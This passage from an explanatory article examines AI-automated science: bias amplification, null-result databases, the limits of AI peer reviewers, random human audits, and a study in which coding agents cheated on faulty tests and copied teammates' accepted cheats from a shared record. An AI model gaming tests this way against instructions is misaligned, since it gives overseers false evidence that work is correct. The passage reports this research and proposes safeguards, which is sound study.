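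Chauhan measures the bias as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, this is 92% minus a replication rate of 36%, or 56 points. The true gap may be smaller, because real effects can also fail to replicate. Chauhan estimates that AI systems could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18, assuming multipliers of 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for automated review. All three are rough guesses based on related research, so the calculation illustrates how biases could compound but does not establish how large the effect is.

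Chauhan proposes databases of null results, and some evidence suggests that failures are useful to AI. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for making new vanadium compounds than experienced chemists did. However, the databases would have to describe null results correctly. Maier reports that 68% of 552 null-result abstracts in the 936-study archive treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Models trained on those abstracts could learn to dismiss real effects.

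### Who would check the records

Human reviewers can't keep up with this much research. Tang and colleagues list 55 reviewers, two of whom also helped build the system, for 140 papers. At the same rate, two reviews for each of 10,000 studies would take nearly 4,000 people. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes a project in which 1,946 agents produced reports in about half an hour, and experts evaluated only a sample.

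AI reviewers are cheap enough to use at this scale. The agents' journal spent $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, less than four cents each. But reviewers that read only the text were poor at telling good work from bad. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The agent editor wrote that they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Similarly, the auditor in an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues did little better than chance without logs and code.

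Running the criticisms as code worked better. An agent turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the saved data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

AI auditors may also share the analysts' blind spots. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families missed the same things. MoltJournal, an experimental server for AI-written papers, tries to choose reviewers from different families and publicly logs every review and decision, according to Torres (2026, *No. 036*). But models can disagree widely, so authors who could choose the reviewing model could pick a lenient one. In a preprint described by Torres (2026, *No. 032*), reviewers' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six between models.

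Random checks would make better use of scarce human reviewers. Suppose an operator submits many studies, 20 of them p-hacked, and a journal gives each study a 5% chance of a full human review. The journal would have a 64% chance of reviewing at least one of the 20. If reviewers found the p-hacking, the journal could check the operator's other work, provided it knew who the operator was.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

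Agents that read one another's records may also learn to cheat from them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test required.

When agents running GPT-5.6-Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

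Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It rejected 171 of 172 instances of cheating, so in this case the reviewer did not have the same fault as the analysts. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

Honest warnings helped if they came early enough. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

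Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is uncertain whether p-hacking would spread in the same way. A shared audit log could create similar conditions, since it would show every agent which analyses had produced a publishable result. One precaution would be to let auditors read the full log but hide it from agents still choosing an analysis. Starting each study with a fresh agent may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat accepted.
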